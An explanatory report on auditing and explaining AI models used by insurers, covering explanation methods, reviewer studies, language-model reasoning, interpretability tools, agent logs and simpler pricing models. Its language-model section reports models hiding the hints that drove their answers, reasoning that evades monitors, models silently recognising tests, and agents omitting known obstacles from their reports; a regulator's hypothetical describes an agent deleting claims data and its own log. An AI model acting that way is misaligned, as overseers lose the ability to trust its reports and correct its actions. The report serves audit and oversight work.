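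The insurer cannot always solve this by describing wider regions, because a simple rule may fail in them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Each explanation they consider consists of a ball around a person on the outer sphere and a linear rule that applies inside it. Every such explanation either has a loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one person in a billion.

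These results don't rule out every outside check. Anchors, an explanation method that states a rule and the range of cases it covers, tries to make that range as wide as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider its explanations auditable for tables with few columns. A consumer group might therefore be able to check the reasons from a short underwriting rule, but not those from a model with 300 inputs. SHAP falls outside the framework because it doesn't state which cases an explanation covers, so outsiders have no definite claim to compare with other people's decisions. An explanation method that passes this audit may still mislead people in other ways, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing necessary but not sufficient for trust.

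### Levels of access

An auditor who can submit invented applicants can test the system without waiting for 30 similar customers to come forward. Being able to choose inputs, run the system and study its outputs is usually called *black-box access*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts it with white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. The paper uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a company developed and deployed the system.

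| Access | What an auditor can do about the €1,000 premium | What the auditor still cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Issued prices and letters only | Compare the applicant with other customers | What she would pay with one detail changed |
| Free querying | Change her age or car and rerun the model | Whether her data were true, and which version set her price |
| Full internals | Read the formula and find the €400 interaction | Whether her data were true |
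| Records, in addition to any of these | Check her data, the version and any manual changes | Nothing more about how the model works |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system freely, because this provides concrete evidence of how that system behaves. Querying provides this evidence only if the auditor is using the model that set the price, which is another reason to reproduce the premium first. The paper also warns that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, and that overly broad access can harm a company's competitive position or expose weaknesses to attackers.

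*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes a compromise for companies worried about trade secrets, called de facto white-box access. An auditor can run any test on the system but cannot copy its parameters. A vendor could offer this to an insurer's supervisor without handing over its product.

For one disputed premium, an auditor can complete every step of the procedure with unrestricted queries to the model and good records. Access to the model's full internals matters more when the auditor wants to know how the model learned a doubtful pattern, since that may require retraining it with different data or settings. With the source code and training data, the auditor can also check whether the insurer ran SHAP properly, as Bordt and colleagues point out, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

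### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Few customers complain, so insurers often rely on employees to catch a model's errors before they do harm. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people do this. In most of the experiments, people given explanations followed the AI more often but were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. They received advice from an AI model that was right for 75% of the listings. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when the AI explained it, up from 69.9% without an explanation. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations still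 raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. But even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only an AI prediction, and others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and no style meaningfully changed accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident than the prediction alone did, but no more accurate.

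An insurer can't assume that its reviewers understand a model just because its explanations are faithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested 200 people with a simulated AI whose rule the researchers had written, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was. After some training, participants had to predict the AI's decisions from charts whose highlighting was meant to show what it had used. They did worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the results for 85% were inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants scored well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule when asked what the AI was using.

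The kind of error also matters. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages. Three other groups saw explanations of which data the algorithm had used and how. The table shows how many people in each group challenged the wrong decisions.

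| Error | List of available data | Explanations of the algorithm's logic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 92–94% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 59–71% |
| A relevant factor ignored | 51% | 31–40% |

People who saw the algorithm's logic were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The group that saw the exact decision rule did worst. Belton and colleagues suggest that this information may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its logic instead of whether the logic was sound. An insurance reviewer could make the same mistake by reading that a price is high because of the driver's age, confirming that the driver is 23, and approving the price. However, the participants were consumers, and trained reviewers might do better.

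Two studies of professionals give little reason to expect much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. About two-thirds received AI recommendations with explanations based on LIME. One version of the AI used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed AI advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Everyone who used an AI saw explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without them. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when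 to overrule the AI, and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

The other study, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), involved fraud analysts, whose work is close to that of an insurer's claims investigators. The analysts took 12% to 31% longer with explanations from LIME and two other methods than with the model's fraud score alone, and performed no better. Their accuracy was 81% to 83% with these explanations and 83% with random ones, so the content of the explanations apparently helped them little. In an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but they were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data.

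Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual statements that the AI found difficult. Showing them only the evidence the AI had collected raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the AI's judgment was right, and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that picked out the relevant evidence didn't make people rely more on wrong advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used AI to help check whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against an absent party. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate overall than people working without it.

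Reviewers in these three studies could compare the AI's answer with a source or a case file. Insurance reviewers can sometimes do the same: a claims handler can look at the photograph behind a "write-off" label, and an underwriter can check a diagnosis against the medical record. For such decisions, a link to the photograph or record will probably help more than a ranking of factors. A reviewer who approves premiums can check the applicant's age and car this way, but not the premium itself.

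### Whether reviewers really overrule the model

US regulators also want evidence that reviewers use their authority to overrule a model. Legal 500 reports that the NAIC's draft Supplement suggests using override rates and escalation rates (how often a case is passed to someone more senior) as evidence. According to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the regulators in August that a reviewer also needs enough information and time to question a result.

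An override rate can be misleading on its own. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, but in about two-thirds of those cases the AI had been right. For every 1,000 decisions, that means:

- The AI gave 250 wrong answers, and people corrected 97 of them.
- People also replaced 208 correct answers with wrong ones.
- They ended up with 639 correct decisions, when accepting every answer would have given them 750.

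An examiner who saw only the 30.5% might take it as a sign of careful review. A rate close to zero is just as ambiguous.

To tell these apart, an examiner could take 50 results that reviewers overruled and 50 that they accepted, and have someone check both groups against the documents. Where the right answer is known, the insurer could also add cases with deliberate errors to the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Suppose it adds 30 applications in which the engine power doesn't match the car's registration. Reviewers who see only the premium and the word "age" will probably approve all of them, however much authority they have, because neither reveals the mismatch.

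## Do language models report their actual reasons?

A language model can give a fluent reason for anything it writes, but in many tests the reason left out what changed the answer. An insurer that relies on these reasons may learn little about why a model recommended denying a claim. The methods in the earlier sections don't help much, because they suit models that turn a fixed list of inputs into one number.

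### What insurers use them for

In the August 2026 presentation recorded in NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best said that insurers use AI mostly in supporting roles. Underwriters usually use it to turn unstructured documents into structured data, and claims adjusters use it to summarize claims. Companies are more cautious about AI agents, which remain mostly in early pilots. Most of the agents Imsirovic sees answer common questions or help with research. EIOPA's 2026 survey also found mainly back-office uses.

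A model in a supporting role can still affect what a customer pays. Suppose a model extracts "smoker" from a medical record that says "former smoker", and the insurer's pricing formula then adds €17 a month. Even a faithful explanation of the price would include smoking but not cover the extraction step, where the mistake happened. Imsirovic listed medical-record extraction and claim summaries among the uses that need meaningful human review, and warned that generative AI can sound confident when it is wrong.

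### Why free text is hard to explain

SHAP could divide the €1,000 car premium between age and car because the formula had two inputs and one output. A language model's input might be a claim file with 40 pages of emails, invoices and reports, and its output might be three paragraphs. Before using SHAP, an analyst would have to decide whether to treat words, sentences or documents as the inputs, and choose a number to divide, such as the probability that the next word is "denied". Each choice could produce a different explanation.

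Removing text also causes problems that removing a feature such as engine size does not. Deleting "not" from "the pipe had not frozen" reverses its meaning. Files also repeat information, so if three documents give the date of the damage, deleting any one of them may not change the model's output, even though the date decides the claim.

Because a language model's output is partly random, the same file can also lead to different recommendations. One different word early in the output can change the rest, since each new word depends on the text so far. Suppose a model recommends denial in 80% of its runs on a file and further investigation in the other 20%. All three of three runs would agree only 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the time. Someone who deletes a document, reruns the model once and gets a different recommendation has therefore learned little about whether the document mattered. They would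 need to compare many runs with the document to many without it.

Insurers can sometimes reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Not every model allows this: *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) ran most of its models at zero but had to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs or assessing their fairness.

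### Asking the model why

When a claims handler asks a language model "Why did you recommend denial?", it can give a clear answer in seconds. The model generates that answer from the text of the conversation after making the recommendation, and nothing in the process ensures that the answer matches how the recommendation was produced.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is better evidence than an answer given afterwards, because the reasoning comes first and can affect the result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as a path

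prompt → written reasoning → answer

The model can also take a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, bypassing its written reasoning. In the paper's main example, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer, while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. A reader can't rule out a shortcut by checking that the reasoning supports the answer, because the reasoning may support the answer even if the model didn't need it to reach that answer.

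### Tests with planted hints

Researchers have looked for such shortcuts since at least 2023. That year, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's examples so that the correct answer was always in the same place. They found that features like this could heavily influence a model's explanations, which could systematically misrepresent the true reason for its answer.

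Those models are long out of date, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a similar problem in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the two studies as showing that models frequently based their answers on a hint without mentioning it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes how one current version of the test works. The researchers choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They count only the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer, so the hint is the likely cause, and a second language model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The score is

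answers that switched to the hint and acknowledged it / all answers that switched to the hint

An insurer could run the same test on 200 old claims that its model correctly recommends paying, adding the line "a senior adjuster thinks we should deny this" to each file. If 50 recommendations change to denial and the reasoning mentions the senior adjuster in 15 of them, the score is 15 / 50, or 30%. In the other 35, a handler would read some other reason for the denial, possibly a persuasive one based on the policy.

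A good score on tests with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary files, where nobody knows in advance what might influence the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 on more general questions.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* compared a model's reasoning across different answers to the same question. The reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning was significantly less similar when its answers were opposite. So a reader may learn little about why a model chose one answer over the other, even from several paragraphs of sensible reasoning. The similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning was false, since two judges can cite the same facts and reach opposite verdicts.

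Written reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it to get the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work that found this, as well as work in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. If this pattern holds, the reasoning may be least reliable for easy claims, which a model can decide without it.

More claims may become easy in this sense as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though largely in tests where they were told to.

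### Editing the prompt and rerunning

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations without planting hints. Their software runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, including real user conversations. A second model looks for unexpected behavior in the responses and suggests causes. The second model then tests each suggested cause by editing the prompt, running the first model again and measuring how often the behavior occurs.

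In one case, a model misstated the range of numbers a short computer program would produce, making this error in 26 of 30 runs. When two of the program's variables were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Standing instructions can also affect the output in ways their author didn't intend. Another model invented a file name because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Similarly, a model that an insurer tells to complete every field of a medical form could invent diagnosis dates.

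A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2, which an insurer could afford for a disputed claim. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured changes as established. They say the written explanations of those changes are often compelling, but that many are probably partly wrong or miss important causes.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Some researchers try to avoid relying on the model's own account by studying its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work tried to follow how parts of a model influence one another and the output. Introducing that work, Jermyn explained that models learn their own strategies during training because nobody programs them directly.

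In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Its activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before it had written any of the second line. A person who read only the finished poem couldn't have known when the model chose the rhyme.

A newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check the description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers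 measure accuracy as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and the double bars again measure distance. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and one that reconstructed activations perfectly would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description of an activation by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout and changing related words to match. They turned the edited description back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something that affected the output. A persuasive written reason alone can't provide that evidence.

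The method could help insurers look for hidden assumptions about customers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred from subtle cues that the user wasn't a native English speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data that paired English prompts with foreign-language answers. The method can also reveal a model's guesses about a user's gender or occupation. An auditor would want to know if a claims model made such guesses, though finding one wouldn't prove that it affected the decision.

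A model's internal activity can also cast doubt on an insurer's own tests. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of them, the translated activity indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognized a test, but in most evaluations the model almost never said so. A model might likewise treat an insurer's invented claims differently from real ones without mentioning it.

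However, the translations can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the method might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring words and confirm them by other means.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that read activations, including this one, helped an AI agent predict if an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. An auditor of a claim denial needs to know what caused it. The translations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but they described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

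Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain its models completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits. Lindsey writes that translating model activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

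Most insurers can't see the activations of a vendor's closed model, so they couldn't use these tools on it. An insurer that runs an open-weight model could try them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code. The insurer should treat the results as leads to investigate.

### Checking a claim denial

Suppose a pipe bursts in an empty house, and a language model drafts a letter denying the claim. The letter says that the owner was away for 74 days, from January 3 to March 18, and that the policy excludes water damage if the home is unoccupied for more than 60 days. The explanation is clear and specific, so a busy handler might sign the letter without checking it.

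The handler should first check the letter against the policy and the file. The policy contains the exclusion, but it requires the house to be empty for 60 *consecutive* days. On page 31 of the file, a neighbor mentions that the owner's son stayed in the house for a week in February. Whichever week it was, the house was never empty for more than about 50 days in a row, so the denial is wrong. The handler can establish this without knowing how the model works.

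An auditor might still want to know what led to the draft, since the same cause could affect other claims. To find out, the auditor edits the file and runs the model 30 times on each version. The results below are invented.

| Version of the file | Drafts recommending denial |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Owner's absence shortened to 20 days | 24 of 30 |
| Adjuster's note saying "I'd deny this one" removed | 6 of 30 |

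The letter gave the length of the absence as the reason for the denial, but shortening the absence to 20 days made little difference, and a drop from 27 to 24 could easily be chance. The adjuster's note, which was not in the letter, had a much larger effect. The insurer should correct this denial, stop giving such notes to the model, and recheck other claims whose files contained them.

If the son had never visited, the denial would have been correct, even though the note led the model to draft it. After confirming the dates, the handler could have given the exclusion as the reason for the denial. But the insurer still could not truthfully say that the model recommended denial because of the dates.

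A summary is harder to check than a denial letter because it can mislead by omission. If the model had summarized the file as "house empty January 3 to March 18", what the handler read would have seemed consistent with the exclusion. An insurer could have someone compare a random sample of summaries with the full files and count how many leave out a fact that matters to coverage.

### What an agent's log can establish

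An agent adds further steps to the record, which might include searching for the policy, requesting a repair estimate, calculating a settlement and ordering a payment. Imsirovic told the regulators that insurers should log an agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and be able to stop the agent and return to a safe state. Imsirovic thinks an agent that routes and pays claims would be one of the most demanding uses.

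Developers are building more of the tools that AI agents would need to pay claims. Imsirovic cited a review of more than 177,000 agent tools, which the UK's AI Security Institute conducted with the Bank of England. Over 16 months, tools that change something in another system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover developers in general, so they don't show how many insurers let agents pay claims.

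| Record | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | What the insurer told the model to do | Which instruction affected the result |
| Retrieved documents and stored memory | What information the model received | Whether the model used it |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent looked up or changed, and when | Why it did so |
| Model version, settings and permissions | Which system acted, and what it was allowed to do | Whether another run would give the same result |
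| Human approvals | Who approved the payment | How carefully they checked |

Logs are often better for disproving a stated reason than for proving one. An agent might write that it denied a claim after reading the customer's policy. If the log shows that it never retrieved the policy and that the prompt didn't include it, the statement is false. But even if the agent did retrieve the policy, the policy might have had no effect on the answer.

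The log should therefore come from the software that carries out the agent's actions, not from the agent's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. If an agent reported that it settled a claim but omitted that the search for earlier claims failed, the log would show the failed search.

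An insurer can change what an agent does by changing its instructions, tools, memory or computing budget, so recording only the model's name isn't enough. Imsirovic described a cyberattack test in which models performed 59% better, without retraining, when the testers let them process ten times as much text. In Imsirovic's view, approving a model may not be the same as approving the system built around it. Even with a complete record, an insurer may be unable to rerun a decision exactly if the vendor has withdrawn the old version. An insurer that expects disputes should therefore negotiate continued access or test important decisions while the version is still available.

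The insurer also has to keep the log where the agent can't alter it. At the same meeting, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov described a hypothetical agent that tries to be helpful by permanently deleting the company's claims data to free up storage. If that agent could also delete its own log, the insurer might lose both the claims data and the record of the deletion.

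## Should insurers use simpler models, or add other safeguards?

An insurer that cannot explain a model well can replace it with a readable one, or keep it and control it in other ways. The choice depends partly on how much less accurate the readable model would be. On public car insurance data, a standard GLM does about 2% worse than the best neural network, but newer readable models close most of that gap.

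### The argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should use models that are interpretable by design in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. Explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

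This goes a little too far, because a statement about one customer can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model. One example is the statement that the applicant with the €1,000 premium would pay €500 with an ordinary car. But someone has to run the model to check that, and the customer can't.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When data come in tables with meaningful columns, complex models often do no better than simple ones. US courts use COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether people will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offenses had similar error rates. Using more inputs also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

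A readable model can end up more accurate than an opaque one because people can see its errors and fix them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed false assumptions and faulty data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The home insurer whose old claims rule made old roofs look cheap to insure could benefit in the same way.

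Readable models also make it easier to use facts that aren't in the database. Suppose an underwriter learns that an old house has just been rewired. With a short GLM, the underwriter can see how much old wiring adds to the premium and subtract that amount. The underwriter can't isolate that amount in an opaque model, and so doesn't know how much to subtract.

Most of Rudin's examples concern yes-or-no predictions, though. Three rules may be enough to predict an arrest, but a car insurer has to distinguish a driver with a 5% chance of a claim from one with a 6% chance.

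### What a simple formula can get wrong

The argument for complex models is that they price risk better, which helps customers as well as insurers. In the invented car premium example, suppose each customer's true expected cost is 400 + 100Y + 100P + 400YP, where Y stands for youth and P for a powerful car. An insurer that allows only separate charges for age and car, and fits them to its customers by least squares, gets 360 + 300Y + 180P.

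| Customer | Share of customers | True cost | Simple formula | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or over, ordinary car | 40% | €400 | €360 | −€40 |
| 25 or over, powerful car | 40% | €500 | €540 | +€40 |
| Under 25, ordinary car | 10% | €500 | €660 | +€160 |
| Under 25, powerful car | 10% | €1,000 | €840 | −€160 |

Anyone can read the simple formula, but it charges young drivers with ordinary cars €160 too much. The errors cancel out across all customers, so the insurer breaks even at first. But if a competitor's model finds the interaction between age and car power and offers those young drivers a €500 premium, they will leave. The insurer keeps the young drivers with powerful cars and loses €160 a year on each. An insurer with 200,000 customers would have 20,000 such drivers and lose €3.2 million a year.

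### How large is the gap in car insurance?

Researchers often test pricing models on a public set of French car liability policies. They typically fit each model to 610,206 policies and test it on another 67,801. The usual measure is Poisson deviance, which for one policy is

2 × [μ − y − y × log(μ / y)]

Here μ is the number of claims the model predicted and y is the number the driver made. If y is zero, the loss is 2μ. A prediction of 0.05 claims gives a loss of 0.10 if the driver makes no claim and about 4.09 if the driver makes one. Researchers average the loss over all the test policies, and a lower average is better.

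The table gives results collected in *Tab-TRM* (2026), which introduced a small neural network that refines its prediction step by step. Each network result comes from averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

| Model | What a person can read | Test loss (× 100) | Improvement on the GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | Everything | 25.445 | |
| GLM | 50 coefficients | 24.102 | |
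| Generalized additive model (GAM) | A curve for each factor | 23.956 | 0.6% |
| Ordinary neural network | Little without further analysis | 23.783 | 1.3% |
| Pairwise network | A chart for each factor and each pair | 23.667 | 1.8% |
| Tab-TRM | Little without further analysis | 23.589 | 2.1% |

Most of the loss comes from chance, since no model can predict who will crash, so a 2.1% improvement is more meaningful than it sounds. It is better to compare how much each model reduces the loss in the first row. The GLM reduces it by 1.343 and Tab-TRM, the best network, by 1.856, so the GLM achieves about 72% of the network's reduction.

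The GLM is also a weak baseline. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, note that it contains no interactions, although an actuary could add some. Their own pairwise network models each factor alone and each pair of factors together, then adds up the results before converting them into a claim frequency. With nine factors, a reviewer could inspect it through 45 charts. Its loss is only 0.3% higher than Tab-TRM's, but its loss in the table comes from averaging ten such networks, each with its own charts. A single pairwise network scored 23.740, which is still better than the ordinary network.

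*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) also reports a gap of similar size on the French data, with a neural network beating a GLM by 1%. The choice of inputs can matter more than the type of model. In *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025), a crude GLM that used only some of the inputs had a loss about 4% higher than a detailed GLM.

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) compared more readable models using private French data on accidental damage. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) cycles repeatedly through the factors, building small decision trees for one at a time, so that each factor gets its own curve. It can also add charts for selected pairs of factors. LocalGLMnet uses a neural network to choose GLM coefficients for each customer.

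| Model | Loss for cost per claim | Loss for number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| GLM built with help from an EBM | 0.7364 | 0.3339 |
| GAM | 0.7365 | 0.3337 |
| EBM | 0.7356 | 0.3337 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.7318 | 0.3336 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.7332 | 0.3338 |
| LocalGLMnet | 0.7340 | 0.3345 |

The readable EBM with pairs did best of these six on both measures, though by tiny margins. The GLM did better than XGBoost on cost per claim in some of the study's statistical tests, even though XGBoost had the lower loss, so the exact order means little. A model outside the table, which boosts the effects of separate factors, reduced the loss for the number of claims by 1.1%.

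An EBM without pairwise terms also gives auditors an exact explanation, because its curves equal its interventional SHAP values on the model's logarithmic scale. For one customer, Krúpová and colleagues found that XGBoost and LocalGLMnet combined up to eight factors at once. LocalGLMnet gives each customer a list of coefficients, but the list doesn't show how they would change if the customer were older.

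Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for car insurance, provided that "interpretable" includes models with curved effects and pairwise interactions as well as basic GLMs. The claim is harder to judge when insurers have thousands of inputs. In the Lumiata study of US health plans, boosted trees helped beat the insurer's own model, but that result doesn't show how well an interpretable model would have done with the same inputs. Insurers can rarely use a short formula for photographs or free text.

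### Using a complex model to improve a simple one

An insurer can also use a complex model for research and keep a GLM for setting prices. The complex model shows which factors interact, and actuaries add those interactions to the GLM's formula. In the invented example, they would add the term 400YP, which corrects all four prices. A reviewer could see the €400 and ask for claims data to support it. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the IAIS lists a similar option, using complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

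Richman and colleagues show how to find the interactions. They kept a fitted GAM fixed, trained a network to add the effect of each of the 36 possible pairs of variables separately, and measured how much each pair reduced the test loss. The best pair was car brand and bonus-malus level, which reflects a driver's past claims. They added that pair and repeated the search, which then selected driver's age and bonus-malus level. An insurer that copied this method should refit the whole formula at the end and test it on fresh data, because the best of 36 pairs tested on the same data will probably look better than it is.

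Krúpová and colleagues used the EBM's curves to group each factor's values, for example into age bands, and gave these groups to a GLM. The table shows that the GLM performed almost as well as the EBM without pairs. They suggest adding the EBM's pairs to the GLM, but did not test this.

Each addition makes the formula harder to follow. Kuo and Lupton illustrated this problem with a much smaller GLM. Suppose a GLM has 20 factors with ten categories each. It needs 180 coefficients, because one category of each factor serves as the reference. An interaction between two factors adds another 9 × 9, or 81, so 15 interactions bring the total to 1,395, not counting the starting value. No reviewer can keep all of these in mind. But at most 35 apply to any one customer, and an auditor can list those and add them up exactly, which is better than having to estimate the shares with SHAP.

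A GLM can also have inputs that people can't interpret. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, wrote each policyholder's details as text, had a language model turn the text into a long list of numbers, then compressed the list and fed it to a GLM. This model beat an ordinary GLM, especially when data were scarce. But its coefficients apply to blends of everything in the text, so none of them measures the effect of age or car alone. The predictions also changed when the researchers added any extra field to the text. An examiner who skipped this model because it is a GLM would miss both problems.

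### Safeguards that do not need an explanation

An insurer that keeps an opaque model can still test and limit what the model does. EIOPA and the IAIS accept such controls when a good explanation isn't possible, but each control catches only certain errors.

**Outcome testing by group** compares a model's predictions with actual results, or compares prices and refusals between groups. If a model predicts 700 claims for a group and the group makes 770, the gap of 70 is about 2.6 times the standard deviation of 26, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer can see that it is undercharging this group without understanding how the model works.

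However, the errors inside a group can cancel out. The simple formula above charges young drivers €750 on average, which equals their average cost, and it is also right on average for drivers with powerful cars. Testing by age and then by car would show no error, although every price is wrong. The errors appear only when the four combinations of age and car are tested separately.

Testing more combinations of factors soon leaves too few claims in each to check the model reliably. Ten yes-or-no factors divide 200,000 drivers into 1,024 groups of about 195. At seven claims per 100 drivers a year, each group makes about 14 claims, with a standard deviation of nearly four. The model's prediction for one group could be wrong by half without the result looking unusual.

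Group tests are even less useful for finding individual mistakes. If 30 of 10,000 young drivers each pay €500 too much because the insurer recorded the wrong car, the group's average rises by only €1.50. To find those drivers, the insurer has to check its records against documents, or tell customers enough about their prices for them to notice the mistake.

**Stability tests** rerun the same cases, or slightly changed ones, to check for unexpected differences in the results. They can show that a vendor has updated its model, that a language model gives a different answer on each run, or that driving another 100 km a year adds €300 to a premium. They don't detect errors that stay the same from one test to the next, such as overcharging everyone in one town by €80.

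**Limits on outputs** stop extreme results, such as a €9,000 quote caused by a clerk typing an extra zero in the engine power. An insurer might require the opaque model's price to stay within 15% of a simple formula's. But this also preserves some of the simple formula's errors. In the example, young drivers with ordinary cars would pay at least €561, even if the opaque model's price of €500 was right. For claims, an insurer can let software approve payments but never refuse them, which prevents automatic wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments.

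**Monitoring** needs triggers that the insurer sets before launch and a named person who must act on them. For example, a rise in refusals from 8% to 12% in a week might suspend automatic refusals until someone finds the cause. Monitoring catches sudden changes and gradual drift, but it misses a fault present from the first day if the insurer measures change against the model's own early results. Having too many triggers also produces frequent false alarms, which staff might start to ignore. With 20 weekly indicators that each have a 1% false alarm rate, staff would get a false alarm about every five weeks.

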